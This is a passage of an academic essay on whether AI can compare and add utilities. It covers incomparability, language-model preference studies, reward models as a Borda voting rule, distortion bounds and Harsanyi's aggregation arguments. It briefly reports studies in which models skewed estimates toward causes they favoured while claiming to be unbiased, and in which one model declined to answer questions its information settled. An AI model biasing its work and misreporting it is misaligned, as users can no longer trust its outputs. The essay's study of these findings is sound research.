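John Broome offers vagueness as an alternative explanation. As a lawyer's salary rises from tiny to enormous, the music career goes from clearly better to clearly worse. In between, Broome thinks, it may be neither true nor false that law is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that small-improvement cases can't establish incomparability, because vagueness would produce them too. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* questions Broome's stronger claim that vagueness rules out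 real incomparability.

Choices alone are unlikely to settle this dispute, since we would expect Ana to hesitate whether the case is one of parity, incomparability or vagueness. But choices can show whether two options are equal.

### How forced choice hides the difference

Suppose a researcher makes Ana choose between a career in law and one in music many times, with no option to answer "neither". She may toss a coin if she thinks they are equal, can't compare them, or doesn't know which is better. In each case she picks law about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the two careers equal scores. Her preferences look complete only because she had to pick one.

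A small improvement would separate these cases. Suppose Ana picks the better-paid law career over the original 88% of the time, a gap of 2 points. Here is how often she would make other choices:

| | Law over music | Better-paid law over music | Law over music, once she has all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careers are equal | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| One is better, but she doesn't know which | 50% | Slightly over 50% | Near 0% or 100% |
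| They are on a par, incomparable or vaguely ranked | 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

In the last case, a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would put music midway between the two law careers, about 0.54 points from each. It would predict that Ana picks the better-paid law career over music 63% of the time and over the original law career 75% of the time. These scores would not distinguish Ana from someone with ordinary but inconsistent preferences.

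Ordinary training data don't include this test, because one comparison per pair can't distinguish a 50% rate from a 90% rate, and the two responses to a prompt are rarely the same text with one small improvement. Goodman also concludes that we can't infer from a single choice of apple pie over sorbet that someone finds the pie at least as good, because she might have found them on a par and had to choose one.

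*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied a test with the same logic to seven language models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items repeatedly, in both orders and with several wordings. Suppose the better-paid law career beats the original 88% of the time, and the original beats music at least half the time. If all three are on one scale with the same kind of noise, the better-paid career must beat music at least 88% of the time. Every model's choices broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

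Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several orderings, each consistent in itself, and so can produce cycles, as a committee can when its members vote on pairs of options. This may be right, but it doesn't show that the items lack a common scale. Two of the four tasks were to say which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. City populations share a scale, yet it took the equivalent of nearly five orderings to explain the answers that one small model, OLMo 3 7B, gave about them. Inconsistent answers can come from patchy knowledge as well as from plural values.

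Researchers could instead offer a third answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models from 2025 a list of someone's preferences and asked questions that the list sometimes left open. When the list didn't settle which of two bundles of goods the person would prefer, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if the other contained 20 items. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks, but on one of them it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that answer even when the list did settle the question. If developers used such models to label training data, the data would contain many preferences that the person never expressed.

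### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

The best-known evidence that language models consistently rank very different outcomes comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Utility here means the models' own preferences, unlike the human trade-offs that GPT-5.4 tried to reproduce. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which one each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders.

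They then fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ. The formula for the chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does with a difference in scores.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would form cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models', and the larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the expected utility of the gambles' outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. These results are good evidence that the answers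 follow an ordering.

A single scale is weaker evidence that every pair of options is comparable. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, even though it didn't compare the options' value. Accuracy on new pairs can also be high when many pairs are incomparable. If 10% of pairs were incomparable, and the utilities predicted those choices at chance and all the others perfectly, accuracy would still be 95%.

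Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have no preference between some outcomes, but their prompt offered no option for this. They judged completeness partly by how decisively a model answered. On certain pairs, some models always answered "A", whichever outcome came first, so averaging the two orders gave each outcome a 50% rate. They interpret this pattern as indifference because averaging made the utilities better at predicting other choices. That improvement is a good reason not to treat the pattern as a preference for one of the outcomes, but a model might also always answer "A" when it can't compare them or is uncertain which is better.

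The formula can also fit choices that fail the small-improvement test, because each outcome has its own spread. If music's spread were 20 times that of either law career, the formula could give the better-paid law career an 88% chance against the original and only a 53% chance against music. It would then describe music as an outcome whose utility varies widely.

### Ten American lives

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to find exchange rates between lives. They varied the number of people N whom each outcome saved, and fitted a curve for each nationality:

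U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Two outcomes are worth the same if their utilities are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives.

The curve makes such ratios very sensitive to a. Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States have the same a, and Japan's curve is 0.5 higher. The exchange rate is then exp(0.5/a). If a is 1, one Japanese life is worth 1.6 American lives, but if a is 0.25, it is worth 7.4. A small a means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, so a slight preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate. The curve also implies that saving 10 people instead of 1 is worth as much as saving 100 instead of 10, even though the first saves 9 more people and the second saves 90 more.

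A commenter in an online discussion of the paper reran the experiment with the published code and got a rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. The original options said only which group would be saved. When the commenter added to each option that the other group would die, the rate fell to 1.7, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The rewording changed the rates but not the order of the groups.

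The commenter suggested that the original question was like asking the model which news it would rather hear. News that an American has been cured of malaria is partly bad, because it reveals that an American had malaria, which is rare. A model could therefore prefer to hear that a Nigerian has been cured without valuing Nigerian lives more.

The paper's lead author replied that the prompt deliberately asked about the state of the world that each piece of news implied, and that adding who dies would change the states being compared. The author called malaria a poor comparison, because people everywhere die of terminal illness, and said the original wording already made it fairly clear that only one group would be saved. The author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

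These replies don't show that the 10 to 1 rate measures how the models value lives. If the models were judging news, the rate isn't the value of a life. If they already understood that the other group would die, saying so should have made little difference. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's utilities correlate highly across languages, option labels and several ways of phrasing the question. But correlations can stay high while the gaps between utilities shrink or grow, so they can't show that an exchange rate is stable.

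The effect of reasoning is reassuring to anyone worried that models will treat people unequally, but it makes measurement harder, because someone has to decide whether the quick answers or the considered ones reveal the model's utility. The considered answers aren't always the better guide to human values, since reasoning moved the price GPT-5.4 put on a longer life further from the one that people's choices implied.

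### Whether the utilities predict anything else

If fitted utilities measure something stable, they should predict a model's behaviour beyond the questions used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This result is meaningful, though the models were still answering hypothetical questions.

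Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. When the models were separately asked which recipient a user should give to, their advice correlated with these preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the recipients low. Their performance on other work hardly depended on who would benefit. On a reading test, two models did slightly better when correct answers would help recipients they ranked highly, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. Longer, multi-step tasks showed no sign of an effect.

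In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested motivation more directly. They fitted utilities that predicted 94% of seven models' choices on new pairs of outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. They preferred the text from a model told to make its best effort 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could notice the difference.

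There is also evidence that a model's values affect its work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, in conversations where the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards that side, and Claude models often insisted that their answers were unbiased. In an exploratory test, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. These results concern broad values, such as wanting good causes to receive money, so they don't show that utilities fitted to forced choices predict effort.

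Exchange rates between goods have been inconsistent across settings. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to diagnose patients or defer the decision, and separately to state how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. The stated weights matched only 24–60% of a model's decisions. Weights inferred from the decisions matched 61–82%, partly because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions. Adding the probability of disease to the prompt changed the inferred weights substantially. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models' stated preferences suggest more concern for others than their choices in games do.

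A model can judge outcomes without being motivated by them, so Zhou and Ackerman's result is compatible with using a model's utilities to evaluate policies. Slama and colleagues' result on donation advice mildly supports doing so. Unstable exchange rates between lives and money are a more serious problem for a legislator who adds the two together.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a single scale is usually part of the definition of a goal. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues worked out when this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). Preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, starting with completeness and transitivity, which here cover gambles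 as well as certain outcomes. The other two, and a fifth axiom about time, are:

- Independence: if Ana prefers the sea to home, she also prefers a half chance of the sea to a half chance of home when the other half of each gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if home ranks between the sea and hospital, some gamble between the sea and hospital is exactly as good as home.
- Consistency over time: an experience adds the same amount of value whatever follows it.

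When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the last axiom requires Ana to be indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives her either a morning at the dentist followed by a week at the sea, or just a week at home. The second gives her either a morning at the dentist followed by a week at home, or just a week at the sea. If the dentist would spoil a week at the sea but not a week at home, she will prefer the second toss and violate the axiom. A developer can sometimes fix this by including the dentist visit in the description of the week that follows.

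Parity and incomparability violate completeness, and trumping violates continuity. So the theorem can't show that goods are comparable, because it assumes that they are.

Defenders of completeness argue that people with incomplete preferences can be led into losses. Suppose Ana has the better-paid law career and swaps it for music, which she considers on a par. She then swaps music for the original, lower-paid law career, which she also considers on a par with music. Each swap seemed acceptable, but she now earns less for the same work. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse. The argument therefore shows that people with incomplete preferences need a memory or a plan, but it doesn't show that they need a complete ranking.

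Peter Eckersley argued against single objectives in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He used theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Here is a case of the kind those theorems build on:

- World 1 has a million very happy people.
- World 2 has the same million, just as happy, plus another million whose lives are worth living but much less happy.
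- World 3 has two million people who are all equally happy, slightly above the average in world 2 but well below the people in world 1.

Many people judge that world 2 is at least as good as world 1, since the extra people harm nobody. They also judge that world 3 is better than world 2, because it is fairer and happier on average, and that world 1 is better than world 3. No utility function can satisfy all three judgments, because they form a cycle.

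Eckersley recommended that systems making high-stakes decisions use either a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, or a probability distribution over several complete rankings. He also proved that such conflicts imply a minimum amount of uncertainty. With the three worlds, every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three judgments, so the chances of breaking each must add up to at least 100%. At least one judgment must therefore have at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

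A defender of utility functions can reply that one of the judgments is mistaken. Many philosophers do reject one, though they disagree about which. The theorems show that the judgments conflict, which doesn't prove that the worlds have no correct ranking. Eckersley's proposal is more convincing as advice for people who don't yet know which judgment to give up.

### Keeping several scores

Another response is to keep a separate score for each good. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz notes that giving each item a list of numbers might represent how two items compare, even if giving each a single number can't. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system receives such a list as its reward and looks for options that no other option beats on every good.

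Suppose the village scores four projects for transport and for health:

| | Transport | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 10 | 0 |
| Drain | 0 | 10 |
| Raised path with a ditch | 4 | 4 |
| Plain path | 3 | 3 |

The council can reject the plain path without an exchange rate, because the raised path is better for both transport and health. It can't reject any of the other three options this way.

A weighted sum would never choose the raised path. If transport's weight is w and health's is 1 − w, the raised path always scores 4, while the better of the bus and the drain scores at least 5. A council that doesn't want to neglect either good might still prefer the raised path, for example by choosing the project whose lower score is highest. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues defend keeping rewards separate, partly because people can then see the available trade-offs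 before deciding and change their priorities later without retraining the system from scratch.

The council still has to choose. It could set weights, require a minimum score for each good, put health first or hold a vote. Each method picks one project from options that the scores alone didn't rank. Chang thinks that people who face options on a par can rationally choose by committing to one, so the village might decide to be a place that puts health first. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not make that commitment for them. An AI system could be programmed to select the drain, but neither its selection nor the council's own vote would show that the drain was better. Unless the council also records that it found the projects on a par, a reward model trained on its decisions will treat the vote as a preference for the drain.

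## Can learned utilities be added across people?

The council has a harder choice if residents disagree about the bus and the drain, because it then has to weigh some people's good against other people's. The same problem arises when developers train a reward model on labels from many people. They usually fit one set of scores to all the labels and treat disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If people actually hold different opinions, fitting one set of scores works as a voting rule, though few developers chose it for that purpose.

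### The voting rule inside a reward model

Jean-Charles de Borda put the rule forward in the eighteenth century. An option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda score if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each response whatever score fits best:

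1. At the best fit, a small change to one response's score no longer reduces the loss. For response y, the effect of such a change is proportional to the gap between how often the model predicts that y will beat a randomly drawn alternative and how often y really does. That gap must therefore be zero, so Borda(y) equals the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) over the alternatives z.
2. This average uses the same pool of alternatives for every response, and it rises whenever r(y) rises.
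3. So a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher r, and vice versa.

The proof doesn't assume that people agree, or that anyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

Borda scores favour options that most people find acceptable, which may not have the highest average utility. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups with different preferences about the length of a summary. All three groups value a medium summary at 1. The first group values a long summary at 4, the second values a short one at 4, and all other values are 0. Long and short summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the reward model ranks them first.

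The ranking also depends on which alternatives developers include. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups compare three responses. When the third response's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, the model's top-ranked response changes from the one with the highest average utility to one with a lower average. This happens even though both groups' preferences stay the same and the example assumes unlimited data.

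Paraphrases cause similar trouble. A language model may produce ten versions of one answer and only one of another. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated answers. Developers can fix this by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but they must then decide what counts as close.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response, so they can't give each one whatever score fits best. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model with this restriction can rank one response above another that every labeller prefers. In practice, then, a reward model only approximates Borda's rule.

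### Consistent choices hide how much people care

Suppose the village has grown to 100 residents. Of these, 60 live on high ground and slightly prefer the bus, while the other 40 live where it floods and badly need the drain.

| | Bus | Drain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 residents on high ground | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 residents in the flood zone | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If these numbers are comparable, the village should build the drain. Whether a reward model would also score the drain higher depends on how consistently people choose. Let β be a number that multiplies each difference in utility before the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability. The higher β is, the less random people's choices are.

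| How often residents pick the bus | β = 5 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| High ground | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| Flood zone | 0.7% | Almost never |
| Everyone | 37.6% | 59.6% |

At β = 5, people on high ground waver because they hardly care, while people in the flood zone almost always pick the drain, so the drain wins most comparisons. At β = 50, both groups are almost perfectly consistent, so the comparisons no longer show that one group cares ten times as much as the other. The bus wins because more people prefer it. The winner changes from the drain to the bus at a β of about 16.

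Noise in people's choices therefore carries information about how much they care, and a reward model can pick the worse option when people choose too consistently. This conflicts with developers' usual efforts to make labellers more consistent. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects also replace the labels for each comparison with the majority's choice, which discards the same information.

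Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that, in the case they analyse, standard training learns an average of people's preferences weighted by the variance of each person's choices. Someone who picks each option half the time has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks the same option 99.3% of the time has a variance of about 0.007. A person's weight therefore shrinks towards zero as their preferences become stronger and their choices more certain.

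### How much utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. In the village at β = 50, choosing the bus gives a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, but the ratio can be much higher in other populations.

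They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 25 for β = 50.

Here is a version of their proof with numbers. A town can fund one of many projects, including a dialysis clinic. About one resident in 40 needs dialysis and values the clinic at 1 and every other project at 0. The other residents value the clinic at 0 and every other project at 0.01. At β = 5, patients pick the clinic over any other project 99.3% of the time, while the other residents pick the other project over the clinic 51.2% of the time. With the right share of patients, these preferences cancel out, and every project, including the clinic, wins exactly half of its comparisons.

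The clinic's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other project the town could choose. But residents split evenly on every pair of projects, so the data would look the same if a different project had the highest average. Asking a million more residents to make one comparison each would only confirm the even split. If the list of projects is long enough, the town is very unlikely to pick the clinic by luck.

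The bound comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is steepest near zero and flattens as the difference in utility grows. At β = 5, a tiny difference changes the win rate about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as a difference of 1 does. A project can therefore make up for neglecting a few people's urgent needs by pleasing many people very slightly.

Standard training does worse than the bound. Without the penalty for departing from the original language model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most about β²/4. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when the penalty keeps the model from using the best response much, so that the choice is between two weaker ones. If labellers mostly compared the weaker responses with the best one, the scores can be badly wrong about which of the two is better. Distortion has no upper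 limit if developers select pairs for comparison in certain ways.

Nash learning from human feedback meets the bound exactly, with or without the penalty. Instead of scoring each response, it looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture the penalty allows. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Nash learning would output each response a third of the time.

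The mixture wins at least half the time against every rival, including the one with the highest average utility. It can have a lower average utility than that rival only if it pleases many people slightly, and the shape of the curve limits how many wins this can bring. But Nash learning can't recover information that the comparisons lack. In the village at β = 50, it would also choose the bus, which wins 59.6% of the time.

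These are worst cases, and nobody knows what β is for real labellers when utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a rough idea of less extreme losses. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used other ratings to measure the result. With Nash learning, the ratio of best to achieved utility averaged 1.28 in the worst-served group. Their method, which gives different mixtures to different and possibly overlapping groups, reduced this average to 1.08. That method can't be applied to a drain that the whole village has to share.

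### Learning more from each person

The bound assumes that each person makes one comparison. If people make several, a method could use the pattern within each person's answers, though Nash learning and standard training don't. Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds for any method that, like these two, rarely picks an option that loses to every other option.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how much repetition would help. If a resident picks the bus with probability p and the drain with probability q, her difference in utility between them is

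(1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …]

Here p² is the chance that she picks the bus twice in a row, p³ the chance that she picks it three times, and so on. One comparison per resident lets us estimate only the first term. Each repetition adds another term, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially. To detect a difference of Δ in average utility, the number of repetitions per person only has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better.

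Their result holds β fixed, and a high β makes repetition much less useful. At β = 20, the bus wins 52.8% of single comparisons in the village, and an estimate based on this formula correctly favours the drain once each resident has compared the two projects eight times. At β = 50, each resident would have to compare them about a thousand times. The theory also treats each answer as a fresh random draw, but people remember what they said. Real datasets contain little repetition. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three votes each.

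Asking each person about different options can also help. Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which researchers can identify the types of people and how common each type is by having each person make two comparisons or choose the best of three responses. These results depend on assumptions about how preferences vary. Shirali and colleagues show that standard training can be partly corrected just by knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person.

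Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator needs no information about who gave which label. It trains the model only to put the more popular option first in each pair, ignoring the size of the majority. This works if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes an option more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The option most people prefer then also has the higher average utility. In a test that didn't assume symmetry, using simulated people based on real survey respondents, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%.

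The villagers' preferences are far from symmetric around their average. On average, residents value the drain 0.34 more than the bus. The forty in the flood zone are 0.66 above that average, and the sixty on high ground are 0.44 below it. At β = 50 the sign estimator would choose the bus, which the majority prefers. Many public decisions similarly involve a small benefit to many people and a large loss to a few.

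### Assuming that everyone is equally noisy

Robbins objected that nothing observable shows how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Randomness in people's choices seems to meet this objection. Doubling Ben's utilities doesn't change how he ranks his options, but in the Bradley–Terry model it makes his choices more consistent, which researchers can observe.

They can draw this conclusion only if Ben's noise stays the same. In the original village of two, Ana expects 3 more from the bus than from the drain, and Ben expects 2.2 more from the drain than from the bus, so the bus has the higher total. At β = 1, Ana picks the bus 95% of the time and Ben picks the drain 90% of the time. If Ben's real difference is 4.4 and he is twice as noisy as Ana, he still picks the drain 90% of the time. The data are identical, but the drain now has the higher total, so the village should build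 it.

Gölz and colleagues, Brodkey and colleagues, and Aiyer and Shao all give everyone the same β. They therefore assume that people whose choices are equally consistent care equally strongly, which is an interpersonal comparison.

There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats β as a labeller's commitment to the task, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats it as a labeller's ability. If they are right, adding utilities learned with a common β gives careful people more influence than distracted ones. Researchers could measure carefulness with questions that have known answers, but they would have to assume that someone who is careful with arithmetic is equally careful with questions about buses and drains.

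Another way to make utilities comparable is to give everyone the same range. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposed limiting each person's utility to between 0 and 1, which it likened to "one person, one vote", but conceded that there is no rigorous basis for adding the numbers. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that averaging answers on a shared rating scale still gives more influence to people whose ratings are more extreme.

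Stretching everyone's answers to fill the range fixes that problem but creates another. If the village sets each resident's preferred project to 1 and the other to 0, the bus averages 0.6 and the drain 0.4. The bus wins because rescaling treats a slight preference on high ground as equal to an urgent need in the flood zone. The result also depends on the list of options. If the council added one project that people on high ground value at 1 and another they value at 0, their scores for the bus and the drain would return to 0.6 and 0.5. The drain would win, even though nobody's opinion of either project had changed.

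### Harsanyi's case for adding

From the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding utilities at all. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out both. The first, the aggregation theorem, has three premises:

- What is better for each person, including under uncertainty, follows the rules of expected utility.
- What is better overall follows the same rules.
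- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that overall good is a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the numbers that describe how each person's good trades off in gambles. The rough argument starts from the premise that overall good can depend only on how good things are for each person. For every person, the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between the utilities of those outcomes, and the same must be true of overall utility. A rule for combining people's utilities that always preserves halfway points has to be a weighted sum.

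The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 2 and halving his weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so a village that accepts all three premises could still choose either the bus or the drain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi to justify learning each person's utilities separately and then combining them in a weighted sum. This method makes the weights visible, but someone still has to choose them.

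Harsanyi's second argument gives everyone's utility equal weight. It imagines an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of society and doesn't know which. A rational observer would choose the society with the highest expected utility, which is the average over its members. To calculate that average, the observer must first compare being Ana with a bus to being Ben with a drain, including having Ana's tastes in the first case and Ben's in the second. Economists call these interpersonal comparisons extended preferences, and the argument assumes the observer can already make them.

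A different objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes preferences among gambles and may not measure even one person's wellbeing. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. One policy gives Ana a wellbeing of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has more total wellbeing, 100 against 72, but the second has more total utility, 12 against 10. Harsanyi's theorem would then support adding something other than wellbeing.

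Greaves replies that this objection assumes wellbeing already had a definite cardinal scale. She tentatively concludes that when the early utilitarians wrote about happiness, their words didn't settle which of several scales they meant. On that view, Harsanyi made their claim precise by choosing one and didn't confuse two quantities. Her reply is convincing if there is no better reason to choose another scale. It is less convincing to someone who thinks utility is pleasure added up over time, because that gives another way to fix the scale, and the result might not match the scale inferred from how people gamble. Greaves also sets aside comparisons between people, so even if she is right about Ana's scale and Ben's, the villagers still don't know how to combine them.

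### Several units and several rankings

Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit without comparing people. They define it as a kind of change that, for each person, adds the same amount of utility wherever that person starts. If an extra pound were worth the same to Ana however many she had, and the same were true of Ben, the pound could be their unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who has such a unit, and who accepts a few standard conditions such as treating people alike, must add up the utilities.

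Sometimes no common unit exists, for example if people's interests are so opposed that no possible change would benefit all of them. In other cases there are several. Suppose a fund will pay every resident £0, £500 or £1,000. On a scale where £0 is 0 and £1,000 is 1, Ana values £500 at 0.9 and Ben values it at 0.2. The fund can pay everyone £500, or toss a coin and pay everyone either £1,000 or nothing. Caradonna and Raines's theory allows at least these three units:

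| What counts as one unit | How to combine Ana and Ben | £500 each | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving some probability from £0 to £1,000 | Add their 0-to-1 utilities | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Moving some probability from £0 to £500 | Divide Ana's by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.2, then add | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Raising the chance of every prize above £0 by the same percentage | Multiply their utilities | 0.18 | 0.25 |

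The sure £500 ranks higher under the first unit, and the coin toss ranks higher under the other two. The first method is relative utilitarianism, the second is a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described, and the third is the Nash product. Multiplying utilities ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms, so the third method is also a sum in its own unit. Caradonna and Raines show that if people's preferences about gambles are varied enough, every common unit leads to one of these methods or a blend of them. This narrows the choice of method considerably, but the theory doesn't determine which of the remaining methods to use.

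It does rule out some familiar calculations. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, two taxes raise the same revenue from three households. Economists often measure a household's utility by how much money it would need to be equally satisfied at a fixed set of prices. Adding up these amounts favours the second tax, but the amounts have no common unit. When Caradonna and Raines rescale the households' utilities to a common unit, the first tax does less harm.

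Caradonna and Raines say that the utilities they use needn't match what anyone feels. Making the pound a common unit treats a pound as worth the same to Ana and Ben, even if Ana is rich and Ben can't afford heating. A common unit lets a planner add utilities consistently, but it doesn't show that a unit of Ana's utility is as good as a unit of Ben's.

### Could a model learn everyday comparisons?

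The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, most comparisons between people are impossible. Utility then only records where an outcome stands in a person's ranking. If the rankings have no top or bottom, we cannot tell whether Ana stands higher in hers than Ben does in his. If they have both, and preferences between gambles fix the distances between outcomes, Hausman thinks the only correct method is to set each person's worst conceivable outcome to 0 and their best to 1. On this view, two people at the bottom of their rankings are equally badly off, because neither has any of what they want.

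This gives the common range a justification that doesn't rely on fairness, but Hausman doesn't recommend the rule. It implies that someone who learns to imagine greater bliss becomes worse off, because her present life is now lower on her scale. He takes this as a reason to reject the idea that wellbeing is preference satisfaction. If he is right, reward models fitted to preferences are the wrong place to look for comparable utilities, however much data developers collect.

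But people compare each other's wellbeing every day. A parent with one evening free decides which child needs help more, and a nurse decides which patient is in more pain. Hausman accepts that people make such judgments, but says there is little reason to think they are comparing how well preferences are satisfied. A model could learn these judgments anyway. Developers could describe Ana's and Ben's situations, ask many people who would gain more from a given project, and train a model on the answers.

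The life-story experiment collected similar data by asking Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. However, extended preferences require judging the touring musician's life by her tastes, and a respondent who hates travelling may have judged it by his own. People may also prefer a life because it is admirable, even if it is worse for the person living it. Asking which person is better off would avoid the second problem and reduce the first.

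A model trained this way would learn what people believe about each other's wellbeing, including their prejudices. If most people in a society agreed with Robbins's man that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, the model could predict new judgments perfectly and still multiply that caste's gains by ten. Developers could look for such errors by asking people who have experienced both situations to compare them, such as residents who have lived on high ground and in the flood zone. Their memories are fallible, and people who move may differ from those who stay, but their answers draw on experience of both situations, which the higher-caste man lacks.

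These judgments are probably most reliable when the difference is large. Nearly everyone would agree that a man whose house floods every winter gains more from a drain than his neighbour gains from a slightly shorter walk. Ana's 3 and Ben's 2.2 are much closer, so the model's answer could easily depend on whom the developers asked.

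## Can learned models predict consequences well enough?

Even if the villagers agreed on how to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's, they would still have to forecast what a bus route or a drain would do. Moore doubted that anyone could predict far enough ahead to show that either choice was right. Learned models now make forecasts of this kind, with very uneven success.

### Choosing with a world model

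A reservoir above the village has a gate that the operator can shut, half open or fully open. A program with a world model could pick a setting in four steps:

1. Encode the situation: turn readings from river gauges, rain radar and soil sensors into a list of numbers.
2. Simulate each action: for each setting, predict the situation an hour later, feed that prediction back into the model to get the next hour, and continue for a day. Because rain is uncertain, repeat this many times with different random draws.
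3. Score the results: give each simulated day a utility, based for example on how many homes flood and how much water remains for the summer, and average over the draws.
4. Pick the setting with the highest average.

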